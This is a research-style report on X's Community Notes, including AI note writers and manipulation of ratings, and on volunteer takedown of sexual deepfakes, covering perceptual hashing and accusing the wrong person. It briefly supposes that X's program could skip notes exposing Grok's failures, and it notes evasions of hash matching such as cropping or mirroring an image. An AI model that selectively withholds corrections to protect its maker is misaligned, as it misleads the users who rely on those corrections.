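Contributors use bird-themed pseudonyms and can't describe their background on their profiles, so readers don't know who wrote a note. Indicator traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity startup that uses an automated process to publish notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Its founder, Alex Dulub, said the aim was to help users and make up for X's limited response to these scams.

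The company may gain from this work, for instance through a better reputation, but a correct warning under a fake video of a celebrity selling a worthless coin still protects readers. The company also has less power than an equally busy rater, because other people must approve its notes before they appear.

A commercial interest becomes harmful when it changes what a note says or which posts get one. A security company could exaggerate a threat, steer readers to its own product or write notes about a competitor. It could also warn about every scam except those involving its customers. There is no evidence that Web3 Antivirus has done any of this. Raters could catch an exaggerated note by checking its sources, but they would struggle to notice missing warnings about a company's customers, because there would be no note to judge. X could reduce the risk by requiring companies to disclose their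 accounts, so that outsiders could look for gaps in what they cover.

### Detecting coordinated ratings

Since May 2025, X's check for suspicious rating patterns has also covered coordination between note writers and raters. Social Media Today explains that X now treats coordinated ratings as coming from one user. In the example of the note with ten Conservative-leaning raters, the five hostile accounts would count as one. Approval in that group would be nine out of 11, or 82%, and the note would stay up.

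It is less clear whether X applies the check to groups that hide notes. In the announcement BetaNews quotes, X said it would stop such ratings from "contributing to notes achieving helpful status". This covers organised efforts to promote notes, but it doesn't clearly cover votes that remove a note's helpful status. The British campaign was a year earlier, so it isn't evidence of how well the newer check works.

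Any such check can also penalise honest people. Two supporters of the same party may follow the same politicians, see the same notes and reject the same ones without any contact. Counting them as one person would weaken a genuine point of view, but if X demands stronger proof of coordination, a careful group can avoid detection by disagreeing now and then.

Freezing a note's status sooner would give opponents less time to bring it down, but it would also give X less time to withdraw a note that proved wrong. The Oversight Board warned that a coordinated group could vote down a published note in the two weeks before Meta makes its status final, and that AI agents will make it easier to create and run many accounts. It advised Meta against initially introducing notes in countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

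### Publishing the data

Outside investigators depend on the code and data that X publishes. Without that material, Indicator could hardly have found five accounts that voted the same way, and Nudo and colleagues couldn't have tested what happens when ten people leave. According to a research submission to the Oversight Board, its analysis of Community Notes was also possible only because X had made the code and data public.

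The same records help manipulators. An organiser can see how each account voted, work out how close a note is to the threshold and learn which attempts succeeded. X's engineers expected this, and one of them explains in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that they couldn't simply add up ratings because the data and algorithm were open.

Keeping the formula secret would do little to stop the simplest attacks. The people running a Telegram channel can tell followers to reject a note without knowing the formula, and the five British accounts needed only to vote against notes they disliked. Secrecy would work better against groups that want to force a bad note into view, because they have to understand how the algorithm judges agreement. Openness still seems worth the risk, since the known campaigns have used crude methods and outsiders found them by examining votes or public appeals.

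Open data is still a limited safeguard. X's files don't show who wrote the post under each note, so Nudo and colleagues could study political leanings in only about 10% of the ratings. Pseudonyms protect contributors from harassment, but they also hid whoever was behind the British accounts. Outside investigations are also slow. Indicator published its findings more than a year after the election, too late for a restored note to inform voters, and only X could have acted in time.

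Outsiders can't yet check Meta's programme in this way. Meta told the Oversight Board that it monitors contributors' behaviour and had found no coordinated manipulation of its notes. It gave the Board only summary figures, in confidence, but said it planned to publish data comparable to X's. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether Meta has missed any manipulation.

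## AI systems as the main authors of notes

AI systems now write most of the notes that appear on X, and X runs the most prolific of them. The company announced in July 2025 that developers could build AI note writers, and it admitted the first in September. Over the next year, the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues. This growth helps with the programme's biggest weakness, the false posts that never get a note, but it also raises the question of whether the crowd is still doing the correcting.

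### From a questioned post to a proposed note

Developers connect their AI note writers to X through a public interface. X supplies lists, called feeds, of posts that users have questioned, and the programs can write notes only on those posts. A single reply of "@grok is this true?" can put a post in the largest feed, and the post moves into smaller feeds as more people ask for a note.

| Feed | What puts a post there | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a helpful human note that it includes |
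|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, highest demand | 428 | 10 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% |

New programs get only the small feed. To use the largest feed, where posts appear earliest, a program needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the past 90 days.

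A program must pass a test on its 50 most recent trial notes before any of its notes reach raters. At least 95% must link to pages that load, and at least 98% must pass an automatic check for abuse. A third check uses a model that X trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that raters had approved, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth. The checks do not test whether a note is true. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the test, 32 had gone on to publish notes and 19 were still active.

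X then sets a daily limit for each program, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

X calculates a program's hit rate over the past 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If the rate over its last 100 notes is higher, X uses that instead. A program with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500, the maximum. If raters found eight of its last ten decided notes unhelpful, the limit drops to two notes a day. Human contributors have no such quota. Their average hit rate is about 1.4%, which would limit a program to roughly five notes a day.

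X labels the proposed notes as AI-generated, shows them to the same human raters as any other note, and uses the same bridging formula to decide whether they appear.

X's own program, the Community Writer, works like this:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and drops most of the others. It keeps only 17% of posts from the largest feed.
2. Two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on Community Notes data, research each remaining post. Each version drafts up to three notes or declines to write one.
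3. X's prediction model picks the best draft from each version, and further filters discard drafts that raters would probably reject. One filter compares screenshots of the post and the cited source. If a note says that a video is old, the source must contain the same video.
4. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if another model predicts failure. This can happen after only three ratings.

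In four weeks of June 2026, the program drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted them about 40,000 times. About 3,600 of these attempts produced a helpful note.

### Notes that Grok drafts and contributors revise

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which involve contributors while a note is still being written. When a contributor with a strong record requests a note, Grok drafts one. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system assesses whether a new version would be a meaningful improvement. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, said at the launch that the ratings and suggestions were also a way to make AI models smarter (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026).

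Revisions improve collaborative notes, but few of the notes end up shown on posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes written by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts on average, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human ones. Even if the 1.8% counts every version separately, only about 3% of the posts got a helpful collaborative note.

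The main problem seems to be a lack of ratings. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, even counting all versions together. X treats each new version as a new note, so its ratings start from zero, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. These notes also tend to cover neglected posts. Nobody had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of the posts, perhaps because few contributors had seen them.

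Contributors' influence on the text depends on the kind of suggestion they make. The system adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. About one suggestion in 20 objected to using AI for notes at all.

### How good the notes are

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

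13.1% of the AI's notes were rated helpful, against 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI had a later start. X showed it a post only after enough users had questioned the post, while people could write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI's notes also had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

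To get around this, the researchers looked at individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, and a note needs support from both sides. The researchers also recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many of each would have appeared could have been due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. Overall, raters judged this program's notes to be about as good as human ones or a little better.

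*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, used far more data but a looser comparison. It covered 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI accounts. Eighteen percent of the AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. But the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, so they may get more posts that clearly need a note.

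R Street also found that, among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of those written by AI were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of those written by humans. These percentages leave out every note that raters disagreed about, so they are weak evidence of how AI writers perform on divisive subjects.

Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. These shares imply that it produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. This doesn't prove that the program writes four times as well, because human notes may attract more ratings by dealing with more disputed posts. About 9% of the notes it submits are rated helpful.

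Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. In Li and Bakker's study, raters gave this reason in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The program often treated jokes, satire or opinions as factual claims.

It is less clear how well AI writers handle AI-made pictures and videos. R Street found that they ticked "manipulated media" on 39% of their notes, compared with 13% for people, and thought this was probably because they are naturally better at spotting fakes. But a program can tick the box wrongly. Li and Bakker found that their program had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. It had no reverse image search or specialised detector, and it wrote its notes with GPT-5-mini, which caught only 55% of AI-made images in the test by Chrysidis and colleagues.

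### Who controls the notes

For most of the first year, outsiders didn't know who ran the busiest AI accounts. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported in May 2026 that eight accounts had written half of that month's visible notes, and said that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street argued against state regulation of AI partly on the grounds that small operators had built the most productive AI writers, though it admitted it couldn't identify them.

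Miller and colleagues' paper then revealed that X ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. DiResta (2026) counted six such accounts in *Briefing*, a newsletter item written with Indicator's journalists. In September, those six accounts wrote more than 90% of the notes from AI writers and 55% of all helpful notes. X had created the programme so that users rather than the company would decide what needed correcting, and DiResta argued that X had now taken back much of that power.

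According to Miller and colleagues, X's position is that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, passes the same entry test and is subject to the same quotas as everyone else's program. Human raters still decide which notes appear. Whether this answers DiResta's concern depends on who chooses the posts, who has the resources to write on this scale and how much raters can block.

Users help determine which posts get a draft, because their requests and questions fill the feeds. X's software then filters those feeds. When it cuts the largest feed to 17% of its posts, it drops about a quarter of the posts in that feed for which people wrote a helpful note. Because it selects posts that are likely to get an approved note, it will tend to skip falsehoods on which raters would split along party lines.

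The quotas push outside developers in the same direction. A program that writes about obvious scams and has a hit rate of 20% is allowed to submit 500 notes a day, while one that writes about political rumours and has a hit rate of 6% is allowed 22. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a program that deliberately concentrates on US political misinformation, and whose maker expects it will probably get a low helpfulness rating.

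Few outsiders could match X's output. Using several accounts, X's program submitted notes more than 1,400 times a day in June, nearly three times the limit for one account. Outsiders may also run several accounts, as Li and Bakker did, but they have to pay for the AI models. Li and Bakker's budget determined how many notes they could publish, and Mahadevan's page asks readers for donations. DiResta points out that outsiders must also pay for access to Grok or to posts on X, while X's engineers get both free. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't account for differences in running costs.

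X says the rules are the same for everyone, but it may have an advantage in training too. It forbids outsiders to use content from X to train or fine-tune large general-purpose models, while its own program uses a version of Grok trained on years of notes and ratings.

Raters can block any note, and more than 90% of the notes that X's program submits never reach "helpful" status. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes raters blocking an AI-written note that seemed not to account for Donald Trump being president again.

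But raters can only stop a note from being officially displayed. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was new, and raters never approved the note, but contributors could still see it. Screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post he later deleted.

Raters also can't approve a note that nobody has written. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no proposal from a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, though some may never have seen the post. Either way, X could switch off its six accounts without changing any rule, and many of these posts would then probably go uncorrected. X has therefore gained a great deal of influence over which posts get a correction and how it is worded, although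 it hasn't regained the power to decide which notes appear.

People still matter as authors. In the same month, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by an AI system, and R Street found no fall in the number of notes written by people up to March 2026.

### What an election bot could not do

DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built her own AI note writer before the 2026 midterms. It watched for note requests about US elections, searched for evidence and drafted corrections, using several models that checked one another's work. She approved each note before it went to raters. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes what went wrong.

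The first difficulty was finding sources the program could read. A note has to cite a source, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Election officials often explain incidents on Facebook or X, which the program may also be unable to read. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere, while the rumour spreads.

When an event is new, there may be no published information for an AI system to find. If a video seems to show a worker tampering with ballots, somebody has to ask the people who were in the room. An AI system generally can't do that, and on election day the officials who could answer are busy running the election. Old rumours about closing times or identity rules are much easier to check, because the answer is already on an official page.

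Even a correct and neutral note may fail with raters. According to DiResta, AI writers wrote thirteen of the accurate notes on the false Los Angeles vote count, and these failed like the rest. AI can write such notes faster and more politely than people, but it can't make raters with opposing views agree. R Street's figures are a little more encouraging, since 15.8% of AI notes on politics appeared, compared with 5.7% of human ones, though the AI writers may have picked easier political posts.

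### More drafts, the same raters

AI can draft an almost unlimited number of notes, but each one still needs about ten people to judge it before it can appear. Suppose contributors give 10,000 ratings a day. If those ratings are spread evenly over 1,000 proposed notes, each note gets ten and can appear. If AI writers double the number of notes to 2,000, each gets five ratings and none can appear. Real ratings are spread far less evenly, but each extra note still competes for them. Most proposed notes already stay undecided, many for lack of ratings.

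X's program eases the problem by discarding most drafts before anyone sees them and deleting notes that get poor early ratings. But if the first few raters happen to share a viewpoint, a note may be deleted before people who would have supported it see it.

Getting more ratings for AI notes would add fewer published notes than R Street suggests. It found 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings and predicted that 6,193 of them would be shown if raters judged them all. This assumes that they would succeed as often as notes that already had a verdict. But R Street's figures imply that about 15,500 other AI notes had failed because their support was politically one-sided. Counting those, about 26% of the notes with enough ratings were rated helpful. At that rate, the 7,040 notes would yield about 1,800.

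R Street also proposes AI raters. Several models trained on the ratings of people with different views would rate notes first and bring promising ones to people's attention, which could save volunteers a lot of time. The AI ratings would count for less than human ones. But X's main defence depends on humans making the decision, so the more weight AI ratings have, the weaker that defence becomes.

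### When Grok needs correcting

The company behind the Community Writer also makes Grok, which generates pictures and answers users' questions about what is true. Grok could therefore be involved at every stage of checking a fake that it generated. When a user asks Grok whether the picture is real, the question puts the post in a feed. Grok then researches the post and drafts a note, and another customised Grok model helps to decide whether the draft is good enough to submit. If these models tend to make the same mistake, checking one against another won't reveal it.

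Something like this happened in Los Angeles. DiResta found that Grok's Collaborative Note on the original viral post at first supported the rumour. Grok had verified the screenshot but not the claim built on it. Another contributor's note cited Grok as proof that the post was correct. Raters approved neither note, and Grok's became accurate over time. The human raters were the only check that didn't depend on Grok, and they are less useful if they also ask Grok before voting.

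X also has a commercial reason to keep its program from writing notes on harmful Grok pictures, since such notes could embarrass the company by drawing attention to Grok's failures. There is no evidence that X has done this, and other contributors remain free to write those notes. Outsiders could test for it by collecting misleading pictures made with Grok and with rival generators, matching them by the number of note requests, and comparing how often X's accounts proposed notes on each group. X publishes the notes its accounts submit, so researchers could do much of this without its help. They would still struggle to learn why the program had passed over a particular post.

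## Volunteer takedown networks

Removing a fake nude, which a community note doesn't do, means finding each copy and persuading its host to delete it. Some volunteers do this for women and children they have never met. In Japan, a private group called Hiiragi Net searches the internet for sexual deepfakes and reports them to the authorities, according to The Japan News' *Japan grapples with deepfake pornography, with laws yet to catch up* (2025). In South Korea, volunteers helped expose Telegram chatrooms in 2024 where members traded fakes of classmates, colleagues and relatives.

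### From a search to a removal

If someone puts a girl's face from a school yearbook on a naked body and posts the picture with the name of her school, a volunteer might find it by searching for school names together with the slang used by people who trade such pictures. These posts often lead to less public places. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied people who make sexual fakes and discuss them on Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Members shared files and instructions through file-sharing services and Telegram. The researchers counted 119,418 comments with pictures or videos on one recurring 4chan thread in 165 days, more than 700 a day. They didn't open these files, so it is unclear how many were fakes, but a small group of volunteers would struggle to check them all.

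Volunteers should record the evidence before reporting a post, because a successful report gets it removed. Nara Prefectural Police (2026) advise saving a screenshot, the web address, the date and time, and the account name. A screenshot of a sexual image of a child can itself be illegal, so it is safer to note the other details and leave the image to the police.

If the picture is on a social network, the volunteer knows which company to ask. Finding the right company for a standalone website takes more work. Public records show which company registered the site's name and which computers deliver its pages, but those computers often belong to Cloudflare, a company that passes pages from a site's own server to its visitors. The lookup then shows Cloudflare's address instead of the real host's.

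Morgan, Farid and Nightingale ran such lookups in early 2026 on 88 sites that hosted AI-made intimate images, 38 of which carried little else. For those 38 sites, the lookups returned a hosting company 43 times, and 33 of those results were Cloudflare, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). In some of these cases, another company may have stored the files.

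The volunteer then asks the platform or host to remove the picture. If it refuses, the volunteer can try other companies. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind AI-made intimate images into 11 categories, including search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. A search engine can stop listing the page, though it can't delete it. Morgan and her colleagues searched Google for the names or addresses of the 38 dedicated sites, not for victims, and found 34 of the sites in the first two pages of results.

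How soon a platform replies depends partly on the law. In Japan, large platforms must publish a contact point for removal requests, investigate each request and normally report the result within seven days. A platform can meet this deadline by refusing the request.

Someone also has to tell the victim. In the United States, volunteers need her permission to trigger the 48-hour removal deadline, and in any country, she may want to go to the police or warn her family. But she may first learn of the picture from this message, and if a stranger sends it, she could mistake it for blackmail.

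If the victim is a child, a volunteer would normally contact the police or the school. Contacting the school can be risky, because a careless message could warn the person who made the images. Chiba Prefecture's *大人のための情報モラル通信* (2025), a newsletter for parents and teachers, says that Japanese police received 79 such complaints involving under-18s from January to September 2025, and that more than half arose between pupils at the same school. Staff can be offenders too. OECD's *Japanese Teacher Sentenced for Possessing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) describes a former elementary school teacher in Nagoya who had sexual deepfakes of real pupils.

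After a removal, the volunteer has to keep searching, because anyone who saved the picture can post it again. When Tsuji and Watanabe wrote *Warning received re operators of app for trading sexually explicit images* (2025), they had been investigating digital sexual abuse in Japan since 2022, and Tsuji had come to believe that the harm never ends.

### What volunteers have achieved

Hiiragi Net doesn't appear to have published how many members it has, how many images it reports or how many of those are removed. Its representative, Sumire Nagamori, told The Japan News that reported cases were only a small part of the total, because many victims don't know about the images or can't speak out. Some victims had lost trust in other people after someone published their names.

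A count by a private Japanese organisation weakly supports her point. Over five months, the organisation found sexually altered pictures and videos of students, many based on yearbook photographs, on social networks. Kyodo News' *Graduation Album Misuse Leads to Sexual Images Being Posted on Social Media* gives the total as 252, but this is the number of people in the headline and the number of images in the summary. Only some of the images involved AI. Japanese police handled 114 cases of AI-made sexual images of children in all of 2025 and 123 in the first half of 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). One case can involve many images, so the gap between the police figures and the organisation's count may be smaller than it looks.

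The South Korean volunteers achieved more through publicity than through removal requests. After journalists reported on the Telegram rooms in August 2024, social media users compiled lists of schools and universities whose students appeared to be targets, and a website mapped them. The lists soon included more than 500 institutions. Many entries came from anonymous tips, so the lists don't show how many institutions had victims.

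In September, Telegram apologised to South Korea's media regulator and removed 25 videos that the regulator had complained about. That month South Korea's parliament also passed a bill to punish people who view or possess sexual deepfakes (Murakami, 2025, *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers*). The volunteers probably contributed to both results, but journalists, victims and politicians were also pressing for action.

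Won Eun-ji, an activist and journalist, took a much slower approach. As a student she had helped expose the "Nth Room" chatrooms, whose operators blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos. She later posed as a man and spent about two years in contact with someone who made sexual fakes of women from Seoul National University. Police arrested him in 2024 with her help. Unlike a removal request, an arrest can stop one person from making new fakes, but few volunteers could spend two years on one offender.

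### A centre with staff and legal powers

South Korea's government also founded a center that does this work full time, the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response. It opened in 2018 and has 46 staff, 23 of whom work on removals. In 2025 the center got 318,000 videos and photographs removed for 10,600 people, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). These figures include hidden-camera footage and real private images as well as deepfakes.

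That is an average of 30 items per person, and about 13,800 a year for each removal worker, or 55 per working day. The centre has its own AI monitoring system, and one request may cover many copies, which could explain how so few people manage this. The figures don't include failed requests, so the centre's success rate is unknown.

Staff can back their requests with threats of legal action. The centre and its 17 regional hubs also offer counselling and legal advice, and collect evidence for prosecutions. A 33-year-old member of the military told AFP that the centre had helped pay for a trauma diagnosis she needed as evidence in court. A volunteer group would struggle to provide this kind of help to thousands of people.

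But the centre could not reach the fakes of her because people had shared them on encrypted apps. Telegram says it removed more than 260,000 groups and channels related to child sexual abuse material in the first months of 2026, according to Montgomery, Asada and Campisi in *Upskirting crimes have long plagued Japan. Now children are becoming offenders*. The company can shut down a whole group at once, while an outsider first has to find it and get in.

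Japan divides takedown work among several bodies. Internet companies founded the Safer Internet Association, whose hotline takes reports, searches for some kinds of illegal material itself and asks sites in Japan and abroad to remove what it finds. It handled about 69,000 items of all kinds in 2024, up from about 45,000 the year before, according to Safer Internet Association's *ホットラインの活動について* (2025). A government-commissioned advice centre helps victims write their own requests but doesn't file them. For some victims under 18, it passes the details to companies it has agreements with, which decide whether to remove the material, according to 違法・有害情報相談センター's *相談実績と事例紹介* (2025). Volunteers who find images of children could use such a channel instead of negotiating with each company.

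### Where volunteers can delete pages themselves

The volunteers who write Wikipedia can remove pages without asking a company, because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers, leaves nearly all decisions about articles to them. In 2023 some volunteers started a project to find and clean up AI-generated text, which often contains invented facts and sources.

Since August 2025, the English Wikipedia has had a faster procedure for deleting AI-generated pages that nobody checked before publishing. Editors normally debate a proposed deletion for about a week. Under the faster procedure, an editor tags the page, and an administrator, who is also a volunteer, reviews it and can delete it immediately. The page must show clear signs of carelessness, such as a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user, or references to books that don't exist. A page can't be deleted this way just because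 an editor thinks its style sounds artificial.

Volunteer deletion works on Wikipedia partly because the evidence is on the page. Anyone can look up a cited book and find that it doesn't exist, whereas nobody can tell from a picture whether the woman in it consented. Mistakes are also easy to correct, since editors can ask an administrator to restore a deleted page. But volunteers can delete an invented biography only from Wikipedia. If someone has copied it to another website, the volunteers have to ask that site to remove it, like anyone else.

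### One report for many copies

A victim can avoid some of the repeated searching if platforms recognise new copies automatically. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults arrange this for intimate images of themselves, whether genuine or AI-made:

1. She selects the picture on her phone or computer.
2. Her device calculates the picture's perceptual hash, the short code that platforms use to recognise copies. It sends only the hash, so nobody at StopNCII sees the picture.
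3. StopNCII shares the hash with participating companies, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit.
4. Each company calculates hashes for pictures on its own service and compares them with the list.
5. If two hashes are close enough, the company checks the picture against its rules and decides whether to remove it.

For photographs, StopNCII uses a hash called PDQ, which consists of 256 ones and zeros, or bits. The program shrinks the picture, ignores its colours and measures how strongly each of 256 broad patterns of light and dark is present. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the others. Shrinking or compressing the picture beforehand changes fine details but barely affects these patterns.

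To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions at which their hashes differ. A shortened example with 16 bits shows how this works:

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | – |
| Smaller copy | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| Different picture | 0010 1011 0100 1110 | 9 |

If the company accepts up to two differences, it recognises the smaller copy and ignores the different picture.

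Two pictures usually count as a match if their full 256-bit hashes differ in no more than 31 bits. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128. If each bit were random, like a coin toss, that difference would nearly always fall between 104 and 152, and an accidental match would be almost impossible. Bits from real pictures aren't that random, and very plain pictures give unreliable hashes, which is one reason to check a match before acting on it.

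Someone who wants to avoid detection can crop the picture heavily, mirror it or add a wide border, any of which may change more than 31 bits. A company that raised the limit to 60 would catch more of these copies but also match more innocent pictures.

The system has other gaps. Operators of sites devoted to abuse have no reason to take part, and a company can't compare pictures on its servers if it can't decrypt them. The victim also needs a copy of the picture to hash, so she can't use the system if a friend has only told her that the picture exists. A volunteer who has found it can't open a case for her.

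### Why new fakes of the same woman get through

The hash is computed from the whole picture, so a new fake of the same woman with a different pose and background will have a different hash, even if her face looks identical in both. The two hashes will differ in roughly as many bits as if the second picture were of someone else. If someone makes 200 fakes of her, she has to find all 200 before they can be hashed.

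Abusive images are easy to make in large numbers. Medeiros and colleagues found 4chan users sharing 156 LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image generator to a particular person. The files targeted 141 female celebrities. Twenty photographs can be enough to make a LoRA, and anyone who downloads it can then generate unlimited pictures of that woman. An Oxford Internet Institute study counted 35,000 models for making synthetic sexual content, with nearly 15 million downloads, according to SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*.

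A platform could search for the woman's face instead. That would find new fakes, but it would also find her holiday photographs, and the platform would have to analyse the faces of everyone else who appears on it. Many victims might reasonably object to a platform keeping a permanent record of their face.

### Whether removals last

No published study seems to have tracked removed fakes to see how many came back. There is better evidence of what happens when a whole site closes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined the US House of Representatives' passage of the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and the shutdown of MrDeepfakes a week later.

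They looked at three other places where people shared or requested sexual fakes: 4chan's "Adult Requests" board and two pornography sites that they call A and B. For each, they used a synthetic control, the same weighted-mix method researchers used to measure the effect of community notes. They built the mix from other pornographic categories on the same site to estimate how many posts the deepfake category would have had without the two events.

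| Category | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate | New contributors per week compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294 | Not known |
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 (no clear change) | Not reported |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 (no clear change) | Not reported |

To see whether chance could explain the increases, the researchers repeated the calculation for other categories as if each had been the target. The deepfake category on site A departed the most from its estimate out of 27 categories. "Adult Requests" also ranked first on 4chan, but among only ten categories, so it had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck. A hacking incident also took 4chan offline for much of the second half of April, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

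The researchers conclude that users mostly moved elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the trade was probably also growing. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that many. However, a post may mean different things on the two sites, and MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end. The increase on site A began in March, before either event, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the new law, the closure and the UK's Online Safety Act, which came into force in stages that spring.

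The study's data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images within 48 hours, so they don't show whether that rule works. The researchers also found no sign that any of the three sites was taking fakes down. A removal may last much longer on a platform that cooperates and keeps the image's hash. The results are most discouraging for private individuals. In a sample of 1,000 threads on "Adult Requests", 86% began with a request for an AI-made sexual fake, and most of these seemed to concern ordinary women, such as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates.

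If a site ignores requests, volunteers can ask the companies that keep it running to stop serving it. The study of 88 sites suggests that the dedicated sites rely heavily on a few companies. Google supplied the security certificates for 31 of the 38 dedicated sites, and the registrar Namecheap had registered 13 of their domain names. The study covers only one point in time and doesn't test what would happen if these companies withdrew.

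MrDeepfakes didn't reopen after it lost an essential supplier. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, lost Cloudflare's services in September 2022 after a public campaign, but that didn't shut it down for good. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how the forum stayed online more than three years later, when a Cloudflare failure took large parts of the internet offline.

Suppliers may also refuse to act. Cloudflare's report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 domains that it stopped serving over child sexual abuse material and none that it dropped voluntarily. This suggests that volunteers have a better chance of success when the images show children rather than adults.

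### Accusing the wrong person

Volunteers who look for images often find clues about who made them, but these clues are usually weaker evidence than they seem, even when volunteers are tempted to publish a name. Murakami describes an elementary school boy in Japan who allegedly made a fake nude of a girl from his sports class, using pictures shared with the class. If a class has 30 members, the source of the photograph narrows the search only to those 30 people, and a volunteer who then names the boy with the worst reputation is guessing.

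Publicly naming suspects can do serious harm. In 2020 a South Korean website called Digital Prison published the names, photographs and phone numbers of people it accused of sex crimes. It accused one university student of asking someone to make sexual fakes of a woman he knew. He denied it, and he died that September. The site also published messages in which a medical professor supposedly tried to buy abusive videos. Police examined his phone and concluded that he hadn't written them.

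Mistakes like this also happen without a dedicated website. 吉川's *インターネットと人権侵害* (2024) describes how people published the personal details of a woman they had mistaken for a passenger in a Japanese road-rage case. Chiba Prefecture's *SNS等における晒し行為について* (2024) warns that police have investigated people who exposed an innocent person based on false information, and that those who only share such posts may also be held responsible.

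Even a correct accusation can do harm. Many of the people who make these fakes are children, and an accusation made against a 12-year-old may follow him for life. Naming the maker can also identify the victim, because classmates may quickly work out whom the fake shows. Lists of schools carry a smaller version of the same risk, since people at a small school may try to guess which girl is in the pictures. Listing a school by mistake frightens everyone there needlessly.

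Hiiragi Net takes its findings to the authorities, who can question people and examine phones before anyone makes a public accusation. Researchers often withhold the names of abusive sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro named 4chan, which was already famous, but not sites A and B, because publicity could send them more visitors. They will give the names to other researchers after checking who is asking. But when reporters asked Google about the advertising on the 88 sites, it said it couldn't investigate without their addresses. Volunteers can avoid this problem by giving the addresses privately to companies that can act on them.

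### Risks to the volunteers

Volunteers who search for images of children may break the law they are trying to enforce. In September 2025, Murakami reported that Japanese prosecutors had difficulty applying the child pornography law to deepfakes because it was written for pictures of real children. Chiba Prefecture later warned in its newsletter that merely possessing a sexual deepfake of a real pupil could be a crime. In 2026, a court sentenced the Nagoya teacher to three and a half years in prison. The OECD describes this as the first case in which AI-made images were treated as illegal under the child pornography law.

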